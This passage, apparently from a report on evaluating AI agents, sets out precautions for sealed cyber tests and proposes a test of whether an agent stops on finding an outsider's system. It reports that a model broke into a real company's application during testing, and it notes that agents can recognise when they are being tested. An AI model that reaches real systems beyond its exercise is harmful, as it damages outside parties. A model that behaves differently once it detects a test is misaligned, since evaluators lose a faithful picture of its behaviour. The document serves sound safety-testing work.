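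AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access for all its internal evaluations. The precautions for other testers follow from the cases:

- Block outside connections by default, and confirm before each batch that an attempted connection fails.
- Make the run stop if a simulated page or tool breaks, so that the agent can't continue on the real one.
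- Give the agent test accounts that have no rights on real systems.
- Have a monitor with the power to halt a run, and name the person who informs anyone affected.

These measures make tests safer but in one respect less informative, because agents may recognise more easily that they are being tested when they use a sealed copy of the web. Testers can reduce this problem by copying real sites in detail onto their own machines. They can also let an agent use live systems if a person approves every action that changes something.

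In the partner's tests, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which may lead an agent to mistake signs of a real system for part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model had already broken into a company's application when it recognised that the account it was in was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. Testers can recreate this situation in a sealed environment, where the agent comes across a simulated system with clear signs of belonging to an outsider. The agent passes if it stops and reports the problem before doing anything else there.
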